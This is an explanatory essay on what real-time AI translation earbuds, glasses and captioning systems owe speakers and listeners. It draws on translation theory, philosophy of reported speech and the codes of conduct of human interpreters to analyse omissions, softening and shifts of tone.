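# Fidelity duties of AI that mediates what people see and hear in real time

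## Systems that translate and filter speech and sight as it happens

A fidelity duty is an obligation to relay another person's words, or other sights and sounds, without changing what they convey. Courts and hospitals have long expected this of human interpreters. Machines now do some of the same work. Earbuds translate a stranger's speech into the wearer's language, phones caption live calls, and glasses read foreign signs aloud. Other devices weaken or remove sounds before they reach the ear. It is an open question what these systems owe speakers and listeners, and when leaving something out, toning it down or rephrasing it becomes dishonest.

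A mediator is a person or system through which one party's words, sounds or sights reach another. The source is what the speaker said, or what there was to hear or see before the mediator handled it. The rendition is what the mediator delivers in its place. Fidelity is how far the rendition keeps the source's content, manner, attribution (whose words they are) and force (what the speaker does in saying something, such as warning, promising or joking). If a pharmacist in Lisbon says "two tablets, and never with alcohol" in Portuguese and a customer's earbud plays "two tablets" in English, the rendition omits the warning in the source, and the customer has no way of knowing that the pharmacist gave one.

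### The cascade and the direct model

Machine interpreting, the automatic translation of what people say as they speak, has two main designs. The older one, the cascade, is a chain of separate models. *Real-time speech-to-speech translation* (Misiunas and Ablavatski, 2025) describes how a speech recogniser turns the audio into text, a translation model translates the text, and a speech synthesiser reads the translation aloud. Products that show captions skip the last step and display the translated text.

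Suppose a manager says "well, that went brilliantly" after a failed demonstration. The recogniser transcribes the four words correctly but loses the sarcasm. The translation model receives only those words and translates them correctly, the synthesiser reads the translation in a pleasant voice, and the listener hears praise. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) lists this loss of tone among the known limits of such cascades, along with the risk that a misheard word becomes a fluent but wrong word in the translation.

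A direct model takes in audio and puts out audio. In the Google system that Misiunas and Ablavatski describe, an encoder compresses the preceding ten seconds of speech, and a decoder predicts the translated audio in small pieces, imitating the speaker's voice. The model doesn't need a written transcript, so in principle the sneer in "brilliantly" can survive. But Google made the training examples by transcribing recordings, machine-translating the transcripts and synthesising the translations in the original voice, so the direct model learned from the output of a cascade. It can pick up a speaker's timbre that way, but it is less clear how much sarcasm or anger it can pick up.

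Neither direct nor cascaded translation is clearly better. Papi and colleagues compared six language models that accept speech with sixteen direct and cascaded systems, all translating speech into text. Cascades were the most reliable overall, although the newest speech models matched or beat them in some settings. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models*, Koudounas, Futami and colleagues (2026) tested 1,248 combinations of system and language. Translation quality differed by only a few points between the best and worst architectures, while naturalness and preservation of the speaker's voice differed by more than 30%. So a closer match to the speaker's voice is poor evidence of a more accurate translation. On short medical clips translated between English and Chinese, listeners preferred a three-stage cascade 70% of the time. The benchmark gave every system the complete utterance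 before it had to produce anything, which live conversation does not allow.

### Starting before the sentence ends

Latency is the delay between the source and the system's output. Waiting for each sentence to finish would improve the translation, but the delay would make conversation harder. *Dynamic Lagging using Stable-Prefix Training for Simultaneous Translation* (2026) describes the two extremes of this trade-off, with quality highest when the entire input is available and latency lowest when translation begins immediately.

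Differences in word order make the problem acute. A German speaker may say *Ich habe den Vertrag gestern in Berlin nicht unterschrieben*, literally "I have the contract yesterday in Berlin not signed". In English, "not" and "signed" would come near the start, but in German both come at the end, so a system that starts translating into English after *Vertrag* has to pause or guess.

Google's engineers settled on a delay of two to three seconds for translation in Meet, the company's video-calling service. In Google's *How AI made Meet's language translation possible* (September 2025), the product manager Huib Kleinhout calls this "sort of a sweet spot", because faster translation was hard to understand and slower translation spoiled the conversation. According to the same article, older chained systems often took 10 to 20 seconds. Two months later, Misiunas and Ablavatski put the delay at four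 to five seconds for chained systems and two seconds for their direct model. The figures for the older systems evidently describe different things, and Google offers no test behind either, so they are best read as the company's comparison with its own earlier systems. The two-second figure also leaves out the time the model needs to compute, so the actual delay is longer. *SimulS2ST-Omni* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that counting computation added about two seconds on average to the delay of its own system.

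He and colleagues also show how a system can learn when to speak. Their training procedure matches each word of the translation to a word of the source and notes the moment at which that source word ends. If *t*<sub>a(i)</sub> is that moment for the *i*-th translated word, the earliest time at which the word may go out is

*T*<sub>i</sub> = max(*T*<sub>i−1</sub>, *t*<sub>a(i)</sub>).

The procedure holds back each translated word until its counterpart in the source speech has arrived, and it keeps the translated words in order. It then groups the words into one-second steps. At each step, the model either waits for more audio or writes some output. In live use, the model has no finished sentence to match against, so it has to estimate from what it learned whether it has received enough audio.

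The system sometimes misjudges. One test recording contains a Chinese phrase for "the sage on the stage", in which the word for "lectern" comes before the word for "sage". When the system processed audio two seconds at a time, it produced "It's called a podium" and then stopped. With four seconds at a time, it translated the phrase correctly. Captions can be rewritten if a line turns out wrong, but audio that the listener has already heard can't be changed. The system would have had to correct the error in a further utterance, and it did not.

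*Dynamic Lagging* takes a more cautious approach to the same problem. It translates each sentence in the training data, along with every beginning of that sentence, and keeps only the part of each partial translation that agrees with the full one. A model trained on these pairs learns to hold back whatever the rest of the sentence might overturn. This reduces false starts but makes the delay uneven.

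### Captions, glasses and filters

Live captions show the translation as text on a screen. On a FaceTime call, translated captions appear while both callers speak, according to Apple's *Use Live Translation on iPhone*. Captions do not convey the speaker's voice, but a reader can glance back at them.

Camera glasses can translate speech, and they can also translate the text on a sign or packet and read the translation aloud to the wearer.

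A perceptual filter removes, weakens or alters selected sounds or sights. Noise-cancelling headphones are a familiar example. A headset could filter sight by blurring or covering an object on its display. Translation products already do some filtering. AirPods use noise cancellation to turn down the other person's voice while playing the translation, as MacRumors reported in *New Live Translation Feature Coming to AirPods 4, AirPods Pro 2* (2025).

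### What is on sale at the end of 2026

Apple launched Live Translation for AirPods in September 2025 and still labels it a beta. It runs on the wearer's iPhone, so the conversation doesn't need to be sent elsewhere. The British consumer organisation Which? tried it with four bilingual speakers and published the results in July 2026 in *We tested Apple's Live Translation feature*. Which? found the translations generally accurate, with some odd errors. An Italian speaker's "British Airways" became "Briti shareway", and a German speaker's remark that her sister had to work this time became "This time I have to work her". The testers found it distracting to hear the speaker and the synthetic voice together, and often looked at the app or the speaker's body language for help. For *I Tested AirPods' Live Translation In Japan*, Jewiss (2026) used the feature for a week in cafés, stations and airports.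 It worked every time, a few seconds behind, and Jewiss never ordered the wrong thing, but replying was the weak point.

Google opened pre-orders for its Intelligent Eyewear on 12 November 2026 (Izadi, 2026, *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*). The frames come from Warby Parker and Gentle Monster and the engineering from Samsung. The glasses start at $395 and have no display, so they can speak to the wearer but cannot cover anything in view (Brown, 2026, *I tested Google's $395 Intelligent Eyewear smart glasses*). In a New York demonstration described in *Google's Intelligent Eyewear is great at translation, but I wouldn't use it for a conversation* (Schenck, 2026), they did well with printed text, a television programme and public announcements that changed language every few seconds. Face to face, the delay was short, but Schenck still caught himself nodding at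 what the other person had said a sentence earlier. The glasses translate in only one direction because they have no loudspeaker for the wearer's reply. Google also offers translation without the glasses. Its *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, from June 2026, announces a model for the Translate app that works with any headphones.

Timekettle's LiveTalk translation earbuds cost $129 and support 54 languages. In *Timekettle LiveTalk AI Translation Earbuds review*, published on 9 November, Jennings (2026) rated the translation excellent but measured a seven-second wait for audio, with text arriving sooner. Two people can wear one earbud each, and Jennings found that this worked best when they adapted to the device by speaking in bursts of no more than seven seconds.

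These are reviewers' impressions, mostly of holiday talk, orders and announcements. They show that the products are usable, but they are much weaker evidence of how often a dose, a date or a "not" is lost or changed, which takes controlled studies to measure.

### Four parties with different interests

At a hospital reception desk with a translation system, a father shouts in Polish that if nobody sees his daughter in the next ten minutes he will take the place apart. As the speaker, he wants his urgency to get through. The receptionist, as listener, needs to know whether this is a threat or exasperation. The hospital, which deploys the system, might like a calmer desk, though its security staff would want the exact words. The system's maker would prefer not to see a clip of its product shouting at a nurse. Translating his words as "he is worried about the wait" would sometimes suit some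 of these parties, but it is not what the father said.

A traveller wearing her own earbuds is both listener and deployer, but in a workplace these are different parties. Google gives organisations administrative controls over speech translation in Meet (Google, 2026), so an employer can decide whether the feature is available to staff whose words will pass through it.

Makers have commercial reasons to put speed and fluency ahead of fidelity, because a buyer notices speed and fluency in the first minute but may never discover a missing qualification. Some also charge extra for features that affect fidelity. Rao (2026), in *These earbuds may be the only translation tool you need overseas*, reports that the standard version of Timekettle's W4 Plus requires a monthly subscription for some of its AI features. Apple, in *Use Live Translation with your AirPods*, warns that outputs "may be inaccurate,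 unexpected or offensive". An offensive output may be a malfunction or an accurate translation of an offensive remark, and a company that treats both as defects has a motive to soften what people say.

The speaker has the weakest position of the four. He usually hasn't agreed to anything, he can't hear the system's version of his words, and often he doesn't know the system is there. Cervantes (2026) notes in *The Timekettle LiveTalk earbuds can play audio, translate, and help you learn a language* that the earbuds look like regular ones, and Schenck found the sound from Google's glasses hard to make out from a couple of feet away.

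### Why the listener usually cannot check

Someone who doubts a live translation or a filtered view cannot set it aside, search for a better source and come back later, as they could with a chatbot's answer. It is also less obvious that what they hear or see is the AI's work.

Live translation is hard to check because the original speech is in a language the listener does not understand and has already ended. Knowing a little of the language or watching the speaker's face offers some protection. Products differ in how well they preserve the original audio. AirPods turn it down, while 9to5Google reported in 2025 that Google Meet keeps it audible but faint. Which? found that users cannot save AirPods conversations in the app, which helps privacy but makes it harder to go back over what a landlord promised, for example. Apple sensibly advises users to check important information for accuracy,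 but a person at a ticket counter has few ways to do so.

Users also have little time to verify a translation, because the other person is waiting for an answer and may read a pause as distrust. Schenck's misplaced nods, made before the meaning was clear, were harmless, but a nod at the wrong moment in a negotiation could pass for consent.

Listeners attribute the translated words to the speaker and judge the speaker by them, so a rude translation makes the speaker seem rude. Imitating the speaker's voice strengthens this effect. Google advertises that speech translation in Meet mimics the speaker's tone and cadence, although Willison (2026) tried it in April and found only a rough imitation. On Pixel phones, Google tells users before each session that the translation is synthetic, so they know the voice is artificial but not which words are wrong.

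Errors are easier to catch when they sound wrong. A listener who hears "Briti shareway" will ask again, but "It's called a podium" is a perfectly good sentence, so the error is easy to miss. As systems become more fluent, a larger share of the remaining errors will probably be of this second kind, and listeners will be less able to rely on their sense that something is off.

### When the system is always on

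Today's products mostly translate on request. An AirPods user presses both stems, and a wearer of Google's glasses taps the frame with two fingers. But the hardware is moving towards continuous use. Warby Parker's *Intelligent Eyewear Glasses & Sunglasses* advertises the frames for all-day wear, with up to nine hours of battery life, and Rao reports that the W4 Plus can translate continuously for over three hours on a charge.

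Small translation errors add up when a system is used all day. If someone living abroad hears 200 translated remarks a day and one in a hundred is wrong in a way that matters (both numbers are invented), that makes two such errors a day and more than 700 a year, spread over neighbours, shopkeepers and colleagues. Most would do no harm individually. A consistent bias is more worrying than scattered mistakes. If the system always makes one colleague sound a little curter than he is, the listener will form a view of him without being able to trace it to any single sentence.

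People also stop noticing equipment that they wear all day. For now, the lag and the overlap of the original and translated voices remind listeners that they are hearing a machine's translation. Reviewers count these as faults, and makers are working to remove them. A system with no perceptible delay and a good copy of the speaker's voice would be far more pleasant to use, but its wearer would have much less reason to remember that the words might not be the speaker's own.

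## What it means for a rendition to be faithful

A translation replaces almost every word the speaker used, so to be faithful it must preserve four other things: content, force, manner and attribution. Content includes the details of a claim, request or promise, such as which heater, which day and how much money. Force is what the speaker is doing with the words. "You'll be here on Friday" may be a prediction, an order or a question, depending on the voice and the setting. Manner covers register (how formal or coarse the speech is), emotion, and hedges such as "maybe" and "I guess". Attribution is who said what, including any words the speaker quotes from somebody else.

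A change in one layer often affects another. For instance, a hedge is part of manner, but removing it can make a threat much firmer.

### Why word-for-word translation fails

The American Translators Association's *Code of Ethics and Professional Practice Commentary* uses the phrase "blind as a bat" as an example. A competent translator looks for an idiom with the same meaning, register and impact, which may not mention a bat.

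Literal translation can damage every layer. Suppose a tenant tells her landlord, "I'm sick of this heater." In a language without that idiom, the sentence may come out as "this heater has made me ill", a content error that will make the landlord worry about carbon monoxide. If she calls it a "damn heater", the dictionary equivalent of "damn" may sound quaint in one language and shocking in another, which changes her manner. If she adds "and your agent was like, not my problem", a literal translation may lose the fact that "was like" introduces a quotation, and the landlord will wrongly attribute "not my problem" to the tenant.

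*On an Alleged Connection between Indirect Speech and Theory of Meaning* (Cappelen and Lepore, 1997) gives a good example of force. A father says "Do you know what time it is?" to a daughter who has come home two hours after her curfew. He is not asking the time, but someone who receives only the words may think he is. The paper also describes a man who says "That was, like, really good" in a heavily sarcastic tone after an awful talk. Anyone who reports that he said the talk was really good misreports him, even though they repeat his words.

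Translating a word the same way throughout a text doesn't make the translation faithful. Nord's *Function plus Loyalty* (2007) discusses the Greek word *porneia*, which in the New Testament can mean prostitution, adultery, incest or marriage with heathens, among other things. Many Bibles use a single word for it throughout, "fornication" in English and *Unzucht* in German. English readers take this to mean sex outside marriage. German readers think of illegal practices that they don't engage in anyway, and conclude that they are fine as they are, although Paul was trying to make his readers change their lives.

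### Truth, fluency and helpfulness

Suppose the tenant says that the heater broke in March, when it broke in May. A faithful rendition keeps "March", because a mediator is answerable only for correctly conveying what she said. If it changed the month to May, the landlord would learn the correct date but not that the tenant may be confused or lying. Reiß and Vermeer (2014) make the same distinction in *Towards a General Theory of Translational Action*, where they say that a translation can be perfectly adequate even if we disagree with what the text claims.

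Fluency is also separate from fidelity, as "It's called a podium" showed. Reiß and Vermeer are less helpful here. In their theory, a translation must first make sense by itself, and matching the source comes second. They point out that readers do not normally compare the two. That order is reasonable for a printed book, which is useless if nobody can follow it, but it is riskier for an earbud. If the system did not catch which day the tenant named and guesses one in a smooth sentence, the landlord has no sign that anything went wrong. A gap, or a spoken "I missed the day", would serve him better. And if the tenant herself rambles and contradicts herself, the rendition should too.

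The landlord might also welcome a summary or a note on the law about withholding rent. Either could be more useful to him than the tenant's actual words, but neither is a rendition of them, and he needs to know which parts came from her.

### One remark in six renditions

A tenant speaks English, and her landlord hears her through earbuds in his own language. She says, "I'm sick of this damn heater. Fix it by Friday or I stop paying rent, I guess."

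The content is a heater she can't stand, a repair, a deadline and what happens if he misses it. The force is a complaint, then a demand and a threat. Her manner is angry and mildly coarse, with some hesitation at the end. She speaks for herself and addresses him. The table gives English equivalents of what he might hear.

| Rendition | What the landlord hears | Layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "I'm fed up with this damn heater. Fix it by Friday or I stop paying rent, I guess." | None |
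| Softened | "I'm not very happy with this heater. Could you fix it by Friday? Otherwise I'd stop paying rent, I guess." | Manner and force |
| Deadline left out | "I'm fed up with this damn heater. Fix it or I stop paying rent, I guess." | Content, and some force |
| "I guess" dropped | "I'm fed up with this damn heater. Fix it by Friday or I stop paying rent." | Manner and force |
| Swearing bleeped | "I'm fed up with this [bleep] heater. Fix it by Friday or I stop paying rent, I guess." | Manner |
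| Recast as a report | "The tenant claims that she is fed up with the damn heater and that she'll stop paying rent, she guesses, unless you fix it by Friday." | Attribution and force |

The softened rendition keeps the heater, the day and the rent, so it would pass a fact check. But it turns the demand into a request, and a landlord with several repairs waiting may well leave this one until last.

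Leaving out the deadline removes only two words but may do the most harm. The rendition keeps the tenant's anger and swearing, so the landlord has no sign that anything is missing. He sends a plumber on Monday, believing he has done what she asked, and then finds that she has stopped paying rent.

"I guess" is harder to judge. She may be undecided, she may see no other option, or it may just be how she talks. Dropping it would make her plan sound firm to the landlord, and replacing it with "perhaps" would make her sound undecided, and either could misrepresent her. The best choice is an equally vague phrase in his language, if there is one.

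The bleep is a marked change, meaning that the listener can notice it. The other alterations in the table are silent changes, which he gets no sign of, except that the recast version reveals that somebody is reporting. The bleep affects only manner, but the listener doesn't know which word it covers and may imagine something much worse than "damn".

In the recast version, "claims" casts doubt on her, but part of what it covers is a demand, which is neither true nor false. Once the demand becomes something she "claims", the landlord can treat it as one side of a story instead of an ultimatum. Reiß and Vermeer state that translators and interpreters usually keep the speaker's first person, so "I meant" does not become "he meant".

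### Samesaying

The American philosopher Donald Davidson wanted to know what makes a sentence like "Galileo said that the earth moves" true. Galileo did not speak English, so the sentence can't be a record of his words. In *On Saying That* (1968), Davidson proposed to read it as two utterances:

Galileo said that. The earth moves.

In the report "Galileo said that the earth moves", the word "that" refers to the reporter's own next utterance, "the earth moves". The report is true if something Galileo uttered makes him and the reporter "samesayers", people who have said the same thing. For this, the reporter needs "words the same in import here and now as his then and there". The reporter's "The earth moves" meets this condition if Galileo's words were "Eppur si muove".

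The analysis fits an earbud well because the earbud produces only the second half of the report, "Fix it by Friday", and leaves out "the tenant said that". By the standard of samesaying, the faithful and bleeped renditions pass and the one without the deadline fails. The softened one is an awkward case, because Davidson requires the two utterances to match in content but allows them to differ in mode. If Jones asserted that Entebbe is equatorial, the reporter's words "Entebbe is equatorial" need not be an assertion. This causes no problem in an ordinary report, where the opening verb can convey the force, as in "she demanded", "she threatened" or "she asked". An earbud that speaks in the first person has no such verb, so the landlord can get the force only from the words and the voice. A test of matching content won't detect its loss.

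Samesaying also allows more than one correct rendition. Davidson imagines a man who says there is a hippopotamus in his refrigerator, then adds that it is roundish, has a wrinkled skin and costs a dime, and that he squeezes two or three for breakfast. At some point it becomes more sensible to report him as talking about an orange. Before that point, there may be no fact about whether he has an odd belief or is using a word oddly. If the tenant says "heater" and everything else she describes fits the boiler, two careful interpreters could render the word differently without either being wrong. Both would still have to include Friday, which is part of what she said on any reading.

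Biro (2021), in *What Galileo Said*, objects that Davidson's two-part analysis can't handle tense, and that the reporter and Galileo therefore don't say the same thing. A live rendition largely avoids this problem because it comes seconds after the source, but a saved transcript doesn't. If the landlord reads "by Friday" in the transcript a week later, he needs to know which Friday she meant.

### Reports made for a particular audience

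Cappelen and Lepore think philosophers have tied reports of speech too closely to the content of the original words. If someone says "I own a very expensive pair of brown Bruno Magli shoes", it is true to report that he said he owns a pair of Bruno Magli shoes. A journalist can sum up a long speech by President Clinton as "Clinton says he'll cut taxes", even if he never used those words. When a professor who is asked about Alice's exam replies "I didn't fail any students", one can report that he said Alice passed. A match in content is not always enough, either. If a teacher explains that a fortnight is two weeks, it is false in most settings to report that the teacher said two weeks are two weeks.

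They conclude that a correct report depends on what the reporter knows about the speaker and the people who will hear the report. They even suggest that for any word in any utterance, some true report leaves it out.

This makes some omissions innocent. If the landlord's wife asks what the tenant was so angry about, "she said she's fed up with the heater" is a good answer, even without Friday or the rent. It is a bad answer for a landlord deciding when to call the plumber. A human reporter can tell these situations apart, but an earbud often has no way to tell what the landlord will do with the sentence, and he may not know yet himself. A listener who hears "she said that" can also tell he may be getting a summary, whereas a first-person voice in his ear gives no such warning. So the point about context, which is right about reports in general, supports keeping details like the deadline in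 a live rendition, even if some other listener could do without them.

Two replies defend the older view by narrowing what counts as saying. *Semantic theory and indirect speech* (1998) separates what someone says from what he literally says. *What is meant by 'what is said'?* uses a sense of "saying" close to that of the philosopher Paul Grice, who distinguished what a speaker says from what he implies. A mediator can't rely on either definition, because conveying only the literal content of the sarcastic remark, that the talk was good, would mislead the listener about the speaker's opinion.

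### Purpose

The German translation scholar Hans Vermeer argued in his skopos theory, named after the Greek word for "aim", that translating is an action, every action has a purpose, and the purpose determines how to translate. He applied this to interpreting as well in a 1989 essay, reprinted in *The Translation Studies Reader* (Venuti, 2012). The client's instruction, called the commission, sets the purpose, and the translator, as the expert, negotiates it with the client. Vermeer treated fidelity as one legitimate purpose among several.

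Vermeer's best example is a disputed will that somebody folded while the ink was wet. A blot leaves it unclear whether each of two nephews gets two hundred thousand francs (*deux cent mille francs*) or one hundred thousand (*à chacun d'eux cent mille francs*). A German court needs a translation that explains both readings. In a novel, that explanation would ruin the story, so the translator should invent a similar ambiguity, perhaps with a misplaced comma. The tenant's "I guess" resembles the blot, and the landlord is more like the court than the novel's reader because he has to act on what she said. The rendition should therefore preserve her doubt.

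But the answer changes with the commission. A repair firm's dispatcher may need only "heater, by Friday". A property company that wants calm conversations could commission the softened rendition, and judged by that purpose, it would be a success.

Reiß and Vermeer write that for translation "the end justifies the means", though they add that purposes must be justifiable, and they rank fidelity to the source last among their rules. They give the example of a medieval chronicle that describes the terror caused by a comet, which people took as a sign of war. A modern reader would only smile at this. To frighten him in the same way, they say, a translator could in principle replace the comet with a foreign power's declaration of war, and only custom keeps us from translating like that. Vermeer writes in his essay that if the gap between source and result grows too large, the result is a rewritten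 text and no longer a translation, but he does not say there how large a gap is too large.

Schäffner's encyclopedia entry *Skopos theory* collects the main objections to the theory. Werner Koller holds that the source text is the standard for judging every translation, whatever the translation's purpose. Andrew Chesterman, who is friendlier to the theory, notes that a translation may fulfil its purpose and still be poor in word choice or style.

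Live mediation adds two difficulties. Vermeer pictures an expert who discusses the commission with a client, but somebody chose the earbud's settings months earlier, and the tenant had no say in them. Reiß and Vermeer also count a translation as provisionally successful as long as nobody protests. The landlord can't protest against a softening he doesn't notice, and the tenant can't hear it, so by this test the best-hidden changes would be the most successful.

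### Where loyalty stops it

Christiane Nord, who works within skopos theory, agrees that purpose guides translation but does not consider every purpose acceptable. Nord quotes Anthony Pym's complaint that the theory produces "mercenary experts" who will fight under any flag that pays, and answers it with a principle of loyalty. Nord uses "fidelity" for a relation between two texts and "loyalty" for a responsibility to people, namely the author, the client and the audience. For example, translating *porneia* as "fornication" everywhere is faithful to the surface of the Greek but disloyal to Paul and his readers.

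Loyalty forbids a translator to turn the author's intentions into their opposite. It also requires a translator who departs from what readers expect of a translation to tell them what has changed and why, as Nord writes in *Scopos, Loyalty, and Translational Conventions*. Nord and the New Testament scholar Klaus Berger did this in their own German New Testament. They used modern expressions such as "sex scandal", explained their method in a long preface, and put an added word in square brackets. Even a reviewer who called the modernisation completely idiotic could see what they had done.

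In the heater example, the rule about intentions prohibits less than one might hope. Dropping "I guess" may break it if the tenant wanted to leave herself a way out and the landlord hears a final decision. But the rule allows softening her demand or leaving out Friday, since neither change reverses what she said. Both changes violate the duty to tell, because the landlord expects to hear what she said and nobody has told him he won't. The bleep satisfies that duty because he can hear it. "The tenant claims" shows him that someone is reporting her words, but it also adds doubt that she didn't express and that works against her.

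Loyalty also requires judging what the speaker intended, and that judgment can be a guess. When a Bible passage is ambiguous, Nord prefers to choose one reading for lay readers, as long as the translators disclose and justify the choice, for example in a footnote. A mediator of live speech can't add footnotes, and a spoken note after every sentence would make conversation impossible. When it can't explain its choice, it has more reason to pass the ambiguity on or to ask the tenant what she meant. The people who design and deploy the earbuds are responsible for this loyalty, since the earbuds themselves can't be loyal to anyone.

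Whether a rendition is faithful can depend on what the speaker wants. If the tenant tells her phone to put the complaint politely, she has chosen the softened version, much as she might ask a friend to help with a letter. If the property company chooses it for her, the landlord hears the same sentence, but she doesn't know that her ultimatum has been removed.

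## What human interpreters promise, and what they do

A professional interpreter working between the tenant and her landlord would be expected to follow a code of conduct when deciding whether to keep "damn" or "by Friday". Courts, health-care bodies and professional associations have written codes that answer many such questions, but recordings of real hearings and clinic visits show that interpreters often fall short of them.

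### What the codes require

The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC) in the United States has six standards on accuracy. Standard 1.1 forbids adding, omitting, distorting or substituting ideas, so interpreters must repeat even what seems redundant, irrelevant or rude. They must also convey formality, tone of voice and visible expressions (1.2) and ask about unfamiliar terms, doubtful meanings and words they did not hear clearly (1.3). The standards require them to watch for their own errors and decide when and how to correct those that affect the meaning or the purpose of the visit (1.4). Interpreters must also check that they can hear and see everyone well enough (1.5) and keep their emotions, biases and opinions out of the interpretation (1.6).

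The *Model Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in the Judiciary*, part of a guide by Hewitt, is a template for state courts in the United States. Its first canon requires interpreters to interpret completely and accurately, without altering, omitting, adding or explaining anything. The commentary derives this from two duties. Interpreters must make sure that the English record reflects precisely what a non-English speaker said, which a judge needs in order to assess a witness. They must also put that speaker on an equal footing with people who understand English, which a defendant needs in order to follow his own trial.

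Equal footing means that a lawyer's question that would baffle an English speaker with the same education should baffle the witness too. Under Indiana Courts' *Interpreter Code of Conduct and Procedure & Disciplinary Process* (2021), interpreters may not simplify a question even when they believe the witness can't follow it, though the witness can ask for an explanation through them. They also may not "tone down, improve, summarize, or edit any statements". The federal standards, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Code of Ethics*, add an explicit duty to correct any error the interpreter discovers during the proceeding.

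Sign-language interpreters follow a different rule about difficult language. NAD-RID (2005), the joint code of the American National Association of the Deaf and Registry of Interpreters for the Deaf, calls for conveying the "content and spirit" of the message in the language that the people present most readily understand. An interpreter may therefore simplify a doctor's question for a deaf patient, whereas a court interpreter in Indiana must keep a lawyer's question as difficult as the original. Both rules make sense where they apply, because the doctor only wants an answer, while the lawyer may have chosen the wording carefully and opposing counsel can object to it.

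The code of the Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators (AUSIT 2012) has especially detailed rules on manner. Interpreters must preserve the speaker's emotions and neither soften nor strengthen what the speaker says. They must convey even an obvious lie in the same manner as the speaker. AUSIT began a review of the code in August 2025, according to NAATI's *AUSIT Code of Ethics and Code of Conduct Review*.

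Conference interpreters are the exception. The 2018 version of the *Code of professional ethics* of AIIC, their international association, has articles on secrecy, qualifications and working conditions, but none on accuracy, tone or correction. Members promise only to work "with all due professionalism". According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy*, one difference between conference and court interpreters is that conference interpreters take on the speaker's delivery and convictions and often adjust the speech.

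That doesn't mean interpreters feel free to change what speakers mean. Jones (2024) discusses a married gay man who felt compromised by a job and wondered whether he had betrayed his "tribe" by correcting the copy. Two scholars had recommended that students debate the case in class. Jones objects that the students would be debating whether to interpret inaccurately on purpose because they disapprove of the speaker, and calls this "very thin ice".

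| Code | Rude speech and tone | Ambiguous or unclear speech | The interpreter's errors | The interpreter's opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCIHC (health care) | Repeat rude remarks; convey tone and formality | Ask for clarification or repetition | Correct those that matter, at a suitable moment | Keep them out of the rendition |
| *Model Code* (US state courts) | Interpret obscenities; convey emotion without mimicry | Interpret incoherent speech as it is; ask when unable to understand | Correct them | Do not express them |
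| Indiana Courts | No toning down; convey tone and emotion | Tell the court, which may order a repeat | Correct them at once and on the record | Stay impartial; do not characterise testimony |
| Southern District of Florida (federal) | Preserve the level of language | No specific rule; report doubts about one's ability | Correct those discovered during the proceeding | Do not express them |
| NAD-RID (sign language) | No specific rule; convey content and spirit | No specific rule; request support when needed | Correct them discreetly and quickly | Do not give them |
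| AIIC (conferences) | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| AUSIT (Australia) | Preserve emotion; do not soften or strengthen | Ask, and tell everyone; in court, keep hesitation and incoherence | Acknowledge and correct them promptly | Do not voice them, even when asked |

### Keeping speech as rough as it was

Washington Courts' *Standards of Practice and Ethics for Washington State Judiciary Interpreters* (2021) applies the duty of fidelity even to small words. If a witness says "No", the interpreter may not make it "No, Your Honor", or change "Uh-huh" to "Yes". If a witness says the police came "at seven", the interpreter may not add "a.m.", even if earlier testimony established that it was morning. Interpreters keep the repetitions in a nervous "I, I, I didn't see it", but they don't imitate a stutter. They may not offer two translations of a single word, such as "eyeglasses or spectacles",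 because the jury might think the witness had hesitated between them.

A witness's style matters because jurors judge honesty, education and intelligence partly from it. Under the manual, interpreters should also translate swearing with an equally offensive expression. Under the Supreme Court of Nevada's *Code of Professional Responsibility*, if a defendant starts shouting obscenities at a witness, the interpreter must interpret all of it for the court, even though it doesn't help the defence.

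The rules on conveying emotion are less settled. AUSIT wants interpreters to maintain it, while Nevada lets them convey it in "slightly diminished form". If a witness weeps, the interpreter should sound sad but not weep, because weeping could look like mockery and the judge and jury can already see the witness's tears. This permission depends on the listener seeing the speaker. On a phone call, the interpreter's voice may be the only clue to how upset the speaker is, so toning down the emotion loses more.

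When a speaker's words are ambiguous, the Washington interpreter keeps the ambiguity if the other language allows it. "Where did the car hit you?" may be about a street corner or a part of the body, and the interpreter leaves that for the lawyers to sort out. If the other language forces a choice, the interpreter has to ask. Russian, for example, has no gender-neutral word for "nurse", so the interpreter needs to know whether the nurse was a man or a woman. Interpreters must also ask when they miss something, however small. One of the manual's examples is an interpreter who isn't sure whether counsel's question contained "did" or "did not".

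Viezzi (2020), in *Rules of Professional Conduct*, compared more than twenty codes and found their demand for accuracy fuzzy and often too categorical. The code of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required interpreters to convey the wording, the whole message and any non-verbal clue. Viezzi considers this too much to ask, especially of community interpreters who aren't highly proficient in one of their languages. Californian court standards treat turning "yes" into "yes, I did" as an addition, but he doubts that it adds any information.

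Viezzi is right that no rendition can keep everything, but his example is less convincing. Although "Yes, I did" may add no facts, it can make a curt witness sound cooperative, which may matter to a jury.

### Conduit or participant

These rules suggest that an interpreter works like a conduit, carrying words from one person to the other and adding nothing. Court codes come closest to this. The *Model Code* tells interpreters to be as unobtrusive as possible and to start communication of their own only when accuracy requires it. In Washington, if a witness makes a gesture that only the interpreter recognises, such as flicking a finger against the neck, the interpreter does not explain it, and a lawyer who wants to know what it meant has to ask.

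The Swedish scholar Cecilia Wadensjö challenged the conduit picture in *Interpreting as Interaction* (1998), which draws on recorded conversations between Swedish officials or medical staff and Russian speakers. She found that interpreters relayed what people said and also coordinated the conversation, for instance by prompting someone to answer or asking what a remark meant. Some of what they said had no counterpart in the original speech. For *Revisiting the Interpreter's Role* (2004), Claudia Angelelli surveyed 293 interpreters in Canada, Mexico and the United States and found that medical interpreters saw themselves as more active participants than court and conference interpreters did.

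Both scholars describe what interpreters do or think they do, which doesn't settle what they should do. The case for a more active role is strongest in medicine. A patient may politely say "yes" to an instruction that makes no sense to him. If the interpreter translates both perfectly and adds nothing, the doctor will believe the patient has understood, so an interpreter who notices the problem has a reason to speak. But the interpreter may be wrong about the patient, and an explanation of "his culture" may be a generalisation that doesn't fit him. Stepping in also takes some control of the conversation away from the doctor and patient. A training manual that Viezzi quotes lets interpreters point out a possible cultural difference but leaves the parties to explore it themselves.

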